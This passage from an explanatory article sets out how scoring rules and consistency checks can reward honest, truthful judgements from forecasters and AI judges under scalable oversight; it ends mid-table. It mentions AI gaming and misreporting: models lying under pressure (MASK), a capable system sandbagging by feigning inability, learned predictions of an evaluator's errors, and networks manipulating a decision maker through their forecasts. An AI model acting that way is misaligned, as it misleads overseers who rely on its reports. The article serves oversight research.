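# How to score judgements so that truthful answers are rewarded

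## Honest, consistent and correct answers

A scoring scheme for judgements is a rule that turns a judge's answers into a number, which someone then uses to pay the judge, train it, or decide whether to keep consulting it. The judge may be a person, such as a forecaster or a code reviewer, or an AI system. Scoring is straightforward when the right answers soon become known, but difficult when whoever needs the judgements can check only a few of them, because checking is expensive or the questions are beyond the checker's skill.

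People who supervise AI systems increasingly face questions beyond their own skill. This problem is usually called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. For example, a system that reviews code better than any engineer on the staff is most useful where the staff cannot redo its work. Honest answers would be very useful there. According to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, people who could trust an AI to be honest might use it to supervise or design other models. But supervisors don't know what such a system can do or what it is disposed to pursue, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds an economic theory of rewards for AI systems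 on that assumption.

### One hundred patches

Suppose a company asks judges whether each of 100 software patches (small changes to existing code) is safe to install. Eighty are safe and 20 contain a security flaw, but nobody at the company knows these numbers. Its engineers have time to audit some of the patches, and the company relies on a judge's answer alone for the rest.

A judge's *belief* is what it thinks is true, and its *report* is what it states. If a judge thinks a patch is 60% likely to be safe but writes down 90%, its belief is 60% and its report is 90%.

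A report is *honest* if it matches the belief, and an answer is *correct* if it matches the facts. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give both notions a formal definition (their word for correct is "truthful"). Let $Y$ be the real status of the patch and $o$ whatever the judge has observed. The answer $y$ is correct if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other answer is more probable by the judge's own lights:

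$$\Pr_{\text{judge}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{judge}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}.$$

An honest answer can be incorrect. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who trusts his linesmen on an offside call when they have got it wrong, and another who wrongly suspects that his excellent linesmen have taken bribes and overrules them. Both referees say what they think, and both are wrong. Similarly, one judge of a software patch might rely on a scanner that missed the flaw, while another might distrust a scanner that is accurate. A judge can also be correct without being honest. For example, it might believe that a patch has a flaw but call it safe to please the programmer who wrote it, and the patch turns out to be fine.

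Honesty and knowledge can be measured separately in language models, at least roughly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about the same fact using neutral prompts and a prompt that pressured them to lie. They took the neutral answers as the model's belief, then measured honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, which are now old, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). When a model's neutral answers disagreed with each other, Ren and colleagues recorded that it had no belief on the point. They treated consistency as evidence that a model held a belief, which is much weaker than evidence that the belief was true.

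*Consistent* applies only to a set of answers, and means that they could all be true together. A judge that says yes to "Is patch 12 safe?" and no to "Is patch 12 unsafe?" is consistent, but both answers are wrong if the patch has a flaw that makes it unsafe. Probabilities are consistent if they fit a single probability distribution, so 70% safe and 30% unsafe are consistent, but 70% safe and 50% unsafe are not. A judge may still honestly report 70% and 50% if it has never compared its two opinions.

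An answer is *truth-tracking* if it would have been different had the facts been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to separate knowledge from lucky belief. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required that a person's belief be true and that the person not hold it in reasonably similar situations where it is false. A judge that calls every patch safe is correct about a sound patch, but its answer doesn't track the truth because it would have said the same if the patch had contained a flaw. An answer can also track the truth without being honest. If a judge distrusts an accurate scanner but copies its verdicts anyway, its answers track the truth but misreport its own opinion.

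A scoring scheme is *incentive-compatible* if a judge does best under it by reporting honestly. For example, a scheme might give one point for every answer an audit confirms and nothing otherwise. If engineers audit each patch with probability $q$, regardless of the judge's answer, and the judge thinks a given patch is safe with probability $p$, then answering "safe" earns $qp$ points on average and answering "unsafe" earns $q(1-p)$. The judge therefore does best to give the answer it thinks more likely. A small $q$ reduces the difference in expected points but doesn't change which answer is better. Friedl and colleagues make the same point with a referee who earns a reward for every call that an infallible video check upholds, and who therefore does best to call what he believes. Judges with false beliefs will still give incorrect answers under such a scheme. The answers also don't show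 how confident a judge is, since a judge that is 51% sure a patch is safe and one that is 99% sure both write "safe".

The argument depends on the judge being unable to predict which patches the engineers will audit. If it can, its answers about the other patches earn nothing, whether or not they are honest. The engineers also have to be right, or at least make unpredictable mistakes. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which may leave honesty the best policy, from systematic ones. If the engineers regularly miss one type of subtle flaw, a judge that has noticed this can earn more by predicting their verdict than by giving its own.

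Saying that an AI system "does best" by answering a certain way need not imply anything about what goes on inside it. For Bergemann and colleagues, talk of a model's preferences can be shorthand for stable patterns in its choices. They also require a scheme to make it worthwhile for a system to reveal its ability as well as its opinion, which has no counterpart in the referee story. They add this because a weak system cannot fake skill it lacks, but a capable one can pass for less capable, for example by appearing unable to find subtle flaws.

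A reward for honesty does not guarantee that training produces an honest system. In Friedl and colleagues' example, a model learns to review code from snippets that an engineer has labelled, all correctly. It may learn to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full marks in training and differ only on flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect, which are the ones that matter. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method relying only on feedback about behaviour can rule out the second policy with certainty if the evaluator would err on some case outside training. Incentive compatibility is still worth having, but it concerns only which answers are rewarded.

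### Judges A and B

Since the company cannot audit everything, it might try a check that needs no audits. It asks each judge about each patch twice, once as "Is this patch safe?" and once, elsewhere in the list, as "Is this patch unsafe?" Each judge gives 200 answers.

Judge A contradicts itself on 5 patches and is right about the other 95. Every patch is either safe or unsafe, so each contradictory pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. A therefore has $2 \times 95 + 5 = 195$ correct answers. Judge B never contradicts itself, but it is wrong about 40 patches and gives two wrong answers on each, so it has $2 \times 60 = 120$ correct answers.

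Suppose the company now applies a contradiction penalty, which depends only on how far a judge's answers conflict with one another. At one point per contradictory pair, A loses 5 points and B loses none. B ranks first despite giving 80 wrong answers to A's 5.

Contradictions between a judge's answers have value as evidence, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out what they establish. A consistency rule states that if questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must be related in a corresponding way, whatever those answers are. For example, if one question asks whether a patch is safe and another asks whether the same patch is unsafe, exactly one true answer is "yes". If a judge's answers break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong, and anyone can establish this without knowing whether the patch is safe. The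 same reasoning applies to forecasts. A judge that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

So A's 5 contradictions prove at least 5 errors and show the engineers 5 patches worth auditing, but not which answer in each pair is wrong. For B, the proven minimum is zero, although it made 80 errors. A lack of contradictions doesn't prove that the answers are correct. In the argument Daoust (2020) sets out, inconsistent propositions cannot be true together, so the true ones form a consistent combination, but not the only one. Each patch allows two consistent pairs of answers, so there are $2^{100}$ consistent ways to answer the whole list, and only one of them is entirely correct.

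Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human strength, is a judge like A. Fluri and colleagues tested its evaluations on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% when the board was rotated or mirrored. Each large change means that at least one of the two evaluations was badly wrong. However, passing this test doesn't show that a program is any good, because a useless program that rated every position as a draw would also pass.

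### A number for truth-tracking

What separates a useful judge from a program that always says "draw" is that its answers change with the facts. For the patches, a simple number captures this. Take the rate at which the judge says "safe" about safe patches and subtract the rate at which it says "safe" about unsafe ones:

$$T = \Pr(\text{says "safe"} \mid \text{safe}) - \Pr(\text{says "safe"} \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

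A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that always says "safe" is right on 80 of the 100 patches but scores $1 - 1 = 0$. A judge that tosses a coin also scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the judge is more likely to say "safe" about an unsafe patch than about a safe one. Statisticians call this score Youden's J.

The scores of judges A and B depend on where their errors fall. Counting only the answers to "Is this patch safe?", B is 60% accurate wherever its 40 errors fall, but its score varies. If all 40 are false alarms about safe patches, B answers "safe" for half the safe patches and none of the unsafe ones, and scores 0.5. If they include all 20 unsafe patches, B answers "safe" for 60 of the 80 safe patches and all 20 unsafe ones, and scores $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$. A has at most 5 of these answers wrong, and scores 0.75 even if all 5 concern unsafe patches.

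| Judge | Contradictions | Correct answers out of 200 | Truth-tracking score $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 195 | 0.75 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 120 | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 160 | 0 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing AI judges by this number, or by balanced accuracy, which is the same thing rescaled to $(T+1)/2$. Their argument starts from what people often want judges for, namely comparing how common something is in two batches. If a share $x$ of a batch is really safe, the judge will call a share

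$$y = a\,x + b\,(1 - x)$$

safe, where $a$ and $b$ are the two rates in the definition of $T$. Between two batches the measured difference is then $(a - b)$ times the real one. A judge with $T = 0.2$ shrinks a real gap of 20 percentage points to 4. Plain accuracy can point to the wrong judge here. In one of their cases two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, and the judge with 85% accuracy caught 76%. On Youden's J the less accurate judge wins, 0.61 to 0.49.

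$T$ is only a proxy for Nozick's condition, which concerns the same patch under different facts, because $T$ compares different patches. Suppose every flawed patch in the batch came from one contractor. A judge that answers "unsafe" whenever it sees the contractor's name would score a perfect 1 without reading the code, and would label the first flawed patch from anyone else "safe". A high $T$ is evidence of tracking to the extent that the batch contains safe and unsafe patches that look alike in other respects.

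To compute $T$, the company needs to know the real status of at least some patches, which it cannot learn by comparing a judge's 200 answers with each other. A score can draw on three sources besides those answers. The company can wait to see which patches cause trouble and then apply a proper scoring rule, under which a judge expects to score best by stating the probability it believes. It can use other judges through peer prediction, which rewards a judge according to how its reports relate statistically to theirs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gives a proof that this method rewards language models for honest reporting, provided that everyone involved starts from the same prior probabilities. Or the company can mix in known-answer questions, which are patches that its engineers have already audited or in which they have planted a flaw.

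## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Suppose the company installs all 100 patches and finds out within a year which had a flaw. It can ask its judges for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so that they can show how confident they are, and later score each probability against what happened.

One obvious way of doing this goes wrong. Say a judge reports a probability $r$ that a patch is safe, and the company pays $r$ points if the patch turns out safe and $1-r$ points if it doesn't. A judge that believes 70% expects

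$$0.7r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.4r$$

points, which grows with $r$. The honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of 100% earns 0.70. Under this linear rule a judge does best to turn every belief above 50% into a report of 100% and every belief below 50% into a report of 0%, so the company is back to yes-or-no answers.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to 1952, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it.

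### Why the honest report scores best

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let $x$ be 1 if the patch is safe and 0 if it has a flaw. The judge's loss is $(r-x)^2$, so lower is better. A judge that believes $p$ and reports $r$ expects a loss of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = r^2 - 2pr + p = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The judge can't change the last term, $p(1-p)$. The first term is zero if $r = p$ and positive otherwise, so an honest report minimizes the average penalty. If the judge believes the probability is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The same formula can score a judge's stated confidence in its own answer, with $x = 1$ if the answer was right.

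The logarithmic rule assigns a loss of $-\ln r$ if the patch is safe and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it has a flaw. The expected loss is $-p\ln r - (1-p)\ln(1-r)$, and setting its slope to zero again gives $r = p$. The forecasting site Metaculus uses variants of this rule, according to LessWrong. The logarithmic rule differs from the Brier score mainly near certainty. If a judge believes the probability is 99% but reports 99.9%, its expected Brier loss rises by less than 0.0001, while its expected logarithmic loss rises by 0.014. A judge that reports 100% and is wrong has an infinite logarithmic loss. A company worried about rare flaws might want such a severe penalty, but one careless answer can then outweigh a year of good ones.

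Both rules are instances of a general recipe from Leonard Savage's work of 1971, of which Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version. Take any convex function $G$ of a probability, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and write $G'$ for its slope. Then

$$S(r, x) = G(r) + (x - r)\,G'(r)$$

is a proper score, with higher being better, and apart from some technical conditions every proper score has this form. The formula describes the tangent to the curve at $r$, and the score is the height of that tangent at 1 or at 0, depending on the outcome. The expected score of a judge that believes $p$ is the height of the same tangent at $p$. Since a convex curve never falls below its tangents, the judge can do no better than to choose the tangent that touches the curve at $p$, which means reporting $r = p$. Choosing $G(p) = -p(1-p)$ gives the Brier score with its sign reversed. Savage was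 not the first to characterise proper rules this way: *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general result for finitely many outcomes in 1956.

### What better information earns

The height of the curve at $p$ is the score an honest judge with belief $p$ expects. Suppose a judge starts at 80% and then sees evidence that moves it up or down. Its possible new beliefs lie on either side of 80%, and because the curve is convex, their average height is at least the height at 80%. So under any proper rule, a judge can expect free evidence to raise its score or leave it unchanged.

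Consider a judge that knows only that 80% of patches are safe. It reports 80% every time and expects a loss of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ per patch. A second judge has a scanner that gives the right verdict on 90% of safe patches and 90% of flawed ones. The scanner passes 74 of the 100 patches, of which 72 are safe, and flags 26, of which 8 are safe. The judge should therefore report 72/74, or about 97%, for the patches that pass and 8/26, or about 31%, for the rest. Its expected loss is

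$$0.74 \times \tfrac{72}{74} \times \tfrac{2}{74} + 0.26 \times \tfrac{8}{26} \times \tfrac{18}{26} \approx 0.075.$$

Both judges are honest, and the rule gives the second a better score because it has more information. A contradiction penalty cannot do this, because both judges are perfectly consistent.

A company that looks only at the total cannot tell whether a judge lost points through ignorance or through overconfidence. It can separate the two by grouping patches according to the probability the judge gave them. Let $w_k$ be the share of patches that received report $r_k$, let $o_k$ be the share of those that were safe, and let $\bar o$ be the share safe overall. Then

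$$\text{average Brier loss} = \sum_k w_k (r_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. It is zero if 97% of the patches reported at 97% are safe, and likewise at every other level. The second sum is *resolution*, which measures how well the judge's reports sort the patches into groups with different safety rates. The final term depends only on the patches.

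| Judge | Reports | Miscalibration | Resolution | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Has the scanner | 97% or 31% | 0 | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Has the scanner and trusts it completely | 100% or 0% | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Overconfidence worsens the score of the judge in the last row, whether it is exaggerating or sincerely thinks the scanner never errs. That judge still scores better than the perfectly calibrated judge in the first row, so LessWrong's page on scoring rules is wrong to equate a lower Brier score with better calibration. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim more carefully, saying that forecasts should be as sharp (as close to certainty) as they can be while remaining calibrated.

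Resolution is closely related to the truth-tracking score $T$. If a judge uses only two levels of report, as this one does, its resolution is zero exactly when $T$ is zero. But resolution does not depend on direction. A judge that read the scanner backwards would have the same resolution, though its miscalibration would worsen its score.

### Risk, rank and effort

The argument for honesty assumes that a judge wants the highest expected score, but people paid in money may accept a lower expected payment to reduce their risk. Suppose the company pays 100 dollars times one minus the Brier loss, and a judge believes a patch is 80% likely to be safe. An honest report earns 96 dollars if the patch is safe and 36 if it isn't. If the judge values a 50% chance of 100 dollars at only 38 dollars, and this dislike of risk doesn't vary with wealth, the best report is 72%. That narrows the gap between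 the two payments from 60 dollars to 44.

Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, work out what such judges report in general. For this kind of constant risk aversion, of strength $\alpha$, the report is the probability $q$ that minimises

$$V(q) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} D(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $V(q)$ is the expected payment to an honest, risk-neutral judge with belief $q$, and $D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $q$ is from the true belief $p$. Under the Brier rule $V$ is lowest at 50%, so the report slides from the belief towards 50%. Some judges have no single probability in mind and evaluate each report by its worst case. One that thinks the chance lies somewhere between 60% and 90% would report 60%. Chambers and colleagues also show that if a scorer knows an upper limit on a judge's risk aversion, it can build a rule that keeps misreports as small as it likes. In the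 example above, cutting the stake to 10 dollars moves the report from 72% to 79%. Small stakes have their own cost, because they give a judge little reason to work.

Prizes for rank can reward dishonest reports even if judges are indifferent to risk. Suppose ten judges believe that a patch is 80% likely to be safe and nine of them say so. If the tenth says 81%, it has an 80% chance of winning outright, while an honest report would only tie it with the others. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster that knew the true probabilities and competed with 30 others on five questions. It finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its five forecasts. The gain from distorting a single forecast became much smaller after about ten questions, so longer contests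 do less harm.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing top-three prizes with a lottery in which better scores buy more tickets. Choosing the number of tickets is delicate, because a judge's chance depends on everyone's total as well as its own. Witkowski and co-authors, who study forecasting competitions with a single prize, solve this by giving each of $n$ competitors a chance of

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\bigl(1 + \text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\bigr),$$

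with proper scores between 0 and 1. This chance rises in a straight line with the judge's own score, so honesty is best. Risk aversion doesn't matter either, since there is only one prize to win or lose. The price is that skill barely shows on a single question. Competing against nine judges that know only the base rate, the judge with the scanner would win 10.9% of the time instead of 10%.

A sound scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty or usefulness once a platform averages or adjusts the scores. If a judge may skip questions and the company publishes its average Brier loss, the judge can lower that average by skipping any question whose expected loss, $p(1-p)$, exceeds it, even if the judge knows $p$ exactly. The judge with the scanner expects a loss of 0.026 on a patch that passes and 0.21 on one the scanner flags. To lower its average, it would skip the 26 flagged patches, which contain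 18 of the 20 flaws. Requiring an answer on every patch removes this incentive.

Averaging a proper score over time can reward dishonest probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged the Brier score over the days a question was open and gave full weight to questions that ended early. They imagine an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen within the year. Those two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but count for only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. Counting every day equally, whether or not the question ends early, would make the rule proper again. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during an earlier US government forecasting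 programme, where other participants voted against a correction.

Finally, gathering information takes money or effort. If the company pays 10 dollars per patch times one minus the Brier loss, using the scanner adds 85 cents to a judge's expected pay. If a scan costs a dollar, the judge will skip it and honestly report 80%. The company can pay more, or choose a rule that rewards effort more strongly. Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu found the best rule for a judge that either makes the effort or doesn't in 2022, and *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The rule is V-shaped, with its lowest expected score at the prior probability. A judge that reports the base rate scores 0.5. A judge that says a patch is riskier than usual scores 1 if the patch has a flaw and 0.375 if it doesn't. One that says a patch is safer than usual scores 0.625 if it is safe and 0 if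 it has a flaw. Every answer has an expected score of 0.5 without a scan, and a scan raises the judge's expected score to 0.66. The scan now adds 1.60 dollars to expected pay, with the same maximum payment. But the company learns only which side of 80% the judge's probability is on.

### Reports that change what happens

So far we have assumed that the judge's predictions don't affect the outcome. In practice, people ask for predictions in order to act on them, so the judge can influence its own score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, because it is as close to 90% as the judge can get without triggering the extra care. These patients therefore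 don't get the extra care, and their risk of death stays at 90%.

One remedy is to ask for a separate prediction for each possible action, but this gives the judge a new reason to lie. Suppose a company has two candidate patches for the same bug and will install the one more likely to work. The first has a 50% chance of working and the second 25%. If the judge reports these probabilities honestly, the company installs the first patch, and the judge's expected loss under the logarithmic rule is 0.69. If it lies and gives the first patch a 20% chance, the company installs the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. These probabilities come from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that, with one judge, no scoring rule that treats actions and outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision maker who always picks the best-looking action gets the one it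 would prefer.

Hudson escapes this result by using at least two judges and scoring each against the others:

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is judge $i$'s proper score for the action taken. Steering the company towards a more predictable action now raises everybody's score together, and the gains cancel. What remains is the incentive to be more accurate than the others about whichever action the company takes. Hudson proves that if the company judges each action by the most favourable prediction anyone made about it, then in every equilibrium it takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every judge is honest about that action. Only scores that sum to zero in this way can achieve it.

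The proof assumes all the judges know the true probabilities, which real judges don't. The zero-sum score also gives judges no positive reason to be honest about actions the company rejects, although a rival can exploit extreme lies. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to manipulate the choice, and their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept improving, and so did the decision maker's results. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how large language models would behave because the problem was so small.

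### Scoring free text

Judges often write a review or an argument, which may be valuable for details that a single probability leaves out. A company could apply the logarithmic rule to a language model's predictions of the next word, as ordinary training does, but that rewards accurate beliefs about wording rather than about the subject. Wu and Hartline (2024) point out in *ElicitationGPT* that this method tends to rank "I don't know" below a wrong answer because people rarely write "I don't know".

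Their alternative converts text into a form that a proper rule can score. They scored students' reviews of each other's homework against the instructor's reviews. A language model first reads the instructor's reviews of one assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point, and the frequencies of agreement and disagreement serve as prior probabilities. Next, it reads the student's review and marks each point as "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned". A proper rule scores these marks against the instructor's, treating "not mentioned" as a report of the prior.

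Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is optimal under this scheme if the language model reads perfectly and if students either know a point for certain or know nothing about it beyond the prior. The second condition suits homework better than forecasting, where most beliefs lie in between. They also prove that, even if the model misreads, a student who hasn't looked at the homework cannot expect to score higher than by answering "I don't know", however the review is written. Lu and colleagues add that honesty stays optimal as long as the model reverses a student's opinion on a point less than half the time. They also adjust the scores for individual points to match the marks that instructors gave the reviews, while keeping the scoring rule proper. All these schemes treat the instructor's text as the outcome, so a student who mentions an error the instructor missed loses points.

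Many developers ask a language model to compare a text with a reference and give it a mark. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested four such grading models, all now outdated, on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The models' marks agreed with human ratings better than any other automatic score did. But in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model, the marks rose significantly after a change that added no information, such as rephrasing the text or stating its claims more strongly.

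Xu and colleagues also built a score that none of the 30 manipulations raised. They split the reference into single claims, ask a language model whether the text supports each one, and subtract the support the text gives to claims from an unrelated reference. Generic praise supports both sets of claims about equally, so it adds nothing to the score. The method is based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another, which rewriting cannot increase unless the writer learns something new. One of the models that failed 20 tests as a direct grader failed none when it answered these narrower questions, so the improvement came from the method.

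The score matched human ratings less closely than the best direct grader did. Its rank correlations on two sets of peer reviews were 0.20 and 0.47, compared with the grader's 0.54 and 0.63. The manipulation tests are also easier to pass for a score that responds weakly to everything. An earlier version, which compares whole texts instead of single claims, passed all 30 of them too, but in 15 of 37 other tests it failed to mark down texts that had lost information, compared with 3 for the claim-by-claim version. The manipulations were fixed in advance, whereas a model trained against the score would search for new ones. The score is also not strictly a proper scoring rule, because it compares one text with another and not with an observed outcome.

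### Outcomes that never arrive

The formulas above need a value for $x$, which the company will often lack. It would not install a patch that its judges call dangerous, so it would never learn whether they were right. If it deducts the Brier loss only for installed patches, a judge can avoid losing points by calling every patch dangerous. If it instead awards one minus the loss for those patches, a judge gains by getting doubtful patches installed. Auditing some patches at random, whatever the judge said, would remove both incentives.

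Flaws can also go unnoticed. Suppose half of them are found within the year and the company records all the remaining patches as safe. A judge that believes a patch is 70% likely to be safe then does best to report 85%, its probability that the company will record the patch as safe. The rule is still proper, but it rewards honesty about what the company will record rather than about whether the patch is safe. If the question is whether an argument holds, the answer may never be known, in which case no score can be computed.

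## Measuring contradictions, and how well they predict accuracy

Even if the company never learns which patches had a flaw, it can compare a judge's probabilities with one another. Counting contradictions was enough for judges A and B because yes-or-no answers either conflict or don't. Probabilities can conflict to different degrees, so a penalty has to measure how much they conflict. One natural measure is the money a bettor could be certain of winning from the judge if the judge took bets at those probabilities.

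### Betting against a judge

Suppose a judge says that a patch is 60% likely to be safe and, elsewhere in the list, that it is 60% likely to be unsafe. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, and assume the judge will buy or sell any fraction of a ticket at that price. A bettor sells the judge half a ticket on "safe" and half a ticket on "unsafe" for 30 cents each, collecting 60 cents. Exactly one of the two events happens, so the bettor pays out 50 cents and keeps 10 either way.

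A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money in every possible case. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when the set is inconsistent. One direction is easy to prove. If the set is consistent, a single probability distribution fits all of it. Under that distribution, every bet at the judge's prices has an expected profit of zero, and so does every combination of bets. No combination can therefore make money in every case.

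The other half uses geometry. The judge's list of probabilities can be treated as a point in space. The consistent lists form a convex shape whose corners are the lists of zeros and ones for the possible outcomes. If the judge's point lies outside this shape, a flat surface separates the point from the shape, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the amount the bettor should stake on each event.

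Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a score. Let $p_i$ be the probability a judge states for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in case $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes $b_i$, positive to bet on an event and negative to bet against it. The guaranteed profit is

$$L(p) = \max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

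The sum is what the bettor wins in case $j$, and the minimum is what the bettor wins in the worst case. The bettor chooses the stakes that make this minimum as large as possible. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. Choosing the stakes is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly unless it is very large.

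Andrews and Sarkar show that $L(p)$ is also the distance from the judge's probabilities to the nearest consistent set, measured as the largest change in any one probability. The judge that said 60% and 60% could become consistent by moving both numbers to 50%. Each moves by 0.1, which is also the bettor's profit per dollar staked.

One of their examples comes from a language model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, or about 0.0111. Raising both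 narrow probabilities by that same amount and lowering the wide one by it would make the forecasts consistent.

The guaranteed profit reflects only the worst contradiction. A judge that gives probabilities of 60% and 60% for one patch scores 0.1, and so does a judge that gives them for all 100, because a bettor gains nothing per dollar by spreading the stakes over more patches. The score also depends on the set of questions, since adding one can raise the profit but never lower it. A consistent judge can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

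### Measuring contradictions with the logarithmic score

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different bettor, who replaces the judge's probabilities with others and earns the difference between the two logarithmic scores. Their measure is the improvement in total score that this bettor can guarantee whatever happens. If a judge gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the improvement is

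$$V = -2 \ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

For the judge that said 60% and 60%, the best replacement is 50% and 50%. Whichever event happens, the bettor loses $\ln(0.6/0.5)$ on one question and gains $\ln(0.5/0.4)$ on the other, for a net gain of about 0.041. (That some consistent set of forecasts beats an inconsistent one in every case is the dominance theorem.)

The two measures differ most near certainty. Suppose one judge says 50% safe and 60% unsafe, while another says 89% safe and 1% unsafe. Both totals miss 100% by 10 points, and the guaranteed profit is 0.05 in each case. On the logarithmic measure, the first judge scores 0.010 and the second 0.057. The second contradiction is arguably more serious, because it leaves unclear whether the risk of a flaw is 1% or 11%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the logarithmic measure is at least 0.01, about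 what the first judge scores. They also report a measure that compares each discrepancy with the random error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulating the world. The pass mark for this measure assumes 400 simulations.

### Why nobody checks everything

The linear programme has to consider every possible case. One patch has two cases, safe and unsafe, so 100 patches have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of events and cases (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*), but the number of cases can double with each new event. If every question concerns a single patch, the company can check one patch at a time. It can't do this if some questions link patches, such as "Are all the patches from this contractor safe?"

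Even a cleverer method is unlikely to find contradictions quickly in every case. If a judge gives a probability of 100% to each of a long list of complicated logical statements, the judgements are consistent only if all the statements can be true together. Checking this is the satisfiability problem of computer science. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case, and most experts believe that none exists.

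So researchers check small groups of questions, which can miss contradictions. Suppose a judge considers three patches and is certain that exactly one patch in each pair is safe. Any two of these three claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because each patch is either safe or unsafe, so at least two patches must match. A company that compares the claims two at a time would find no contradiction, even though a bettor who stakes a third of a dollar against each claim is sure to win at least a third of a dollar.

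### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, each linking two to four questions. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All were about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes the researchers knew. A language model combined these into related questions, such as "Will both of these events happen?" Eight models, all now outdated, answered each question separately, most of them both with and without written reasoning. For each check, the table gives the correlation across forecasters between the average logarithmic violation and the Brier score on the original questions. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

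| Check | What consistency requires | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for the same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $P(A) \le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 0.51 | 0.21 |
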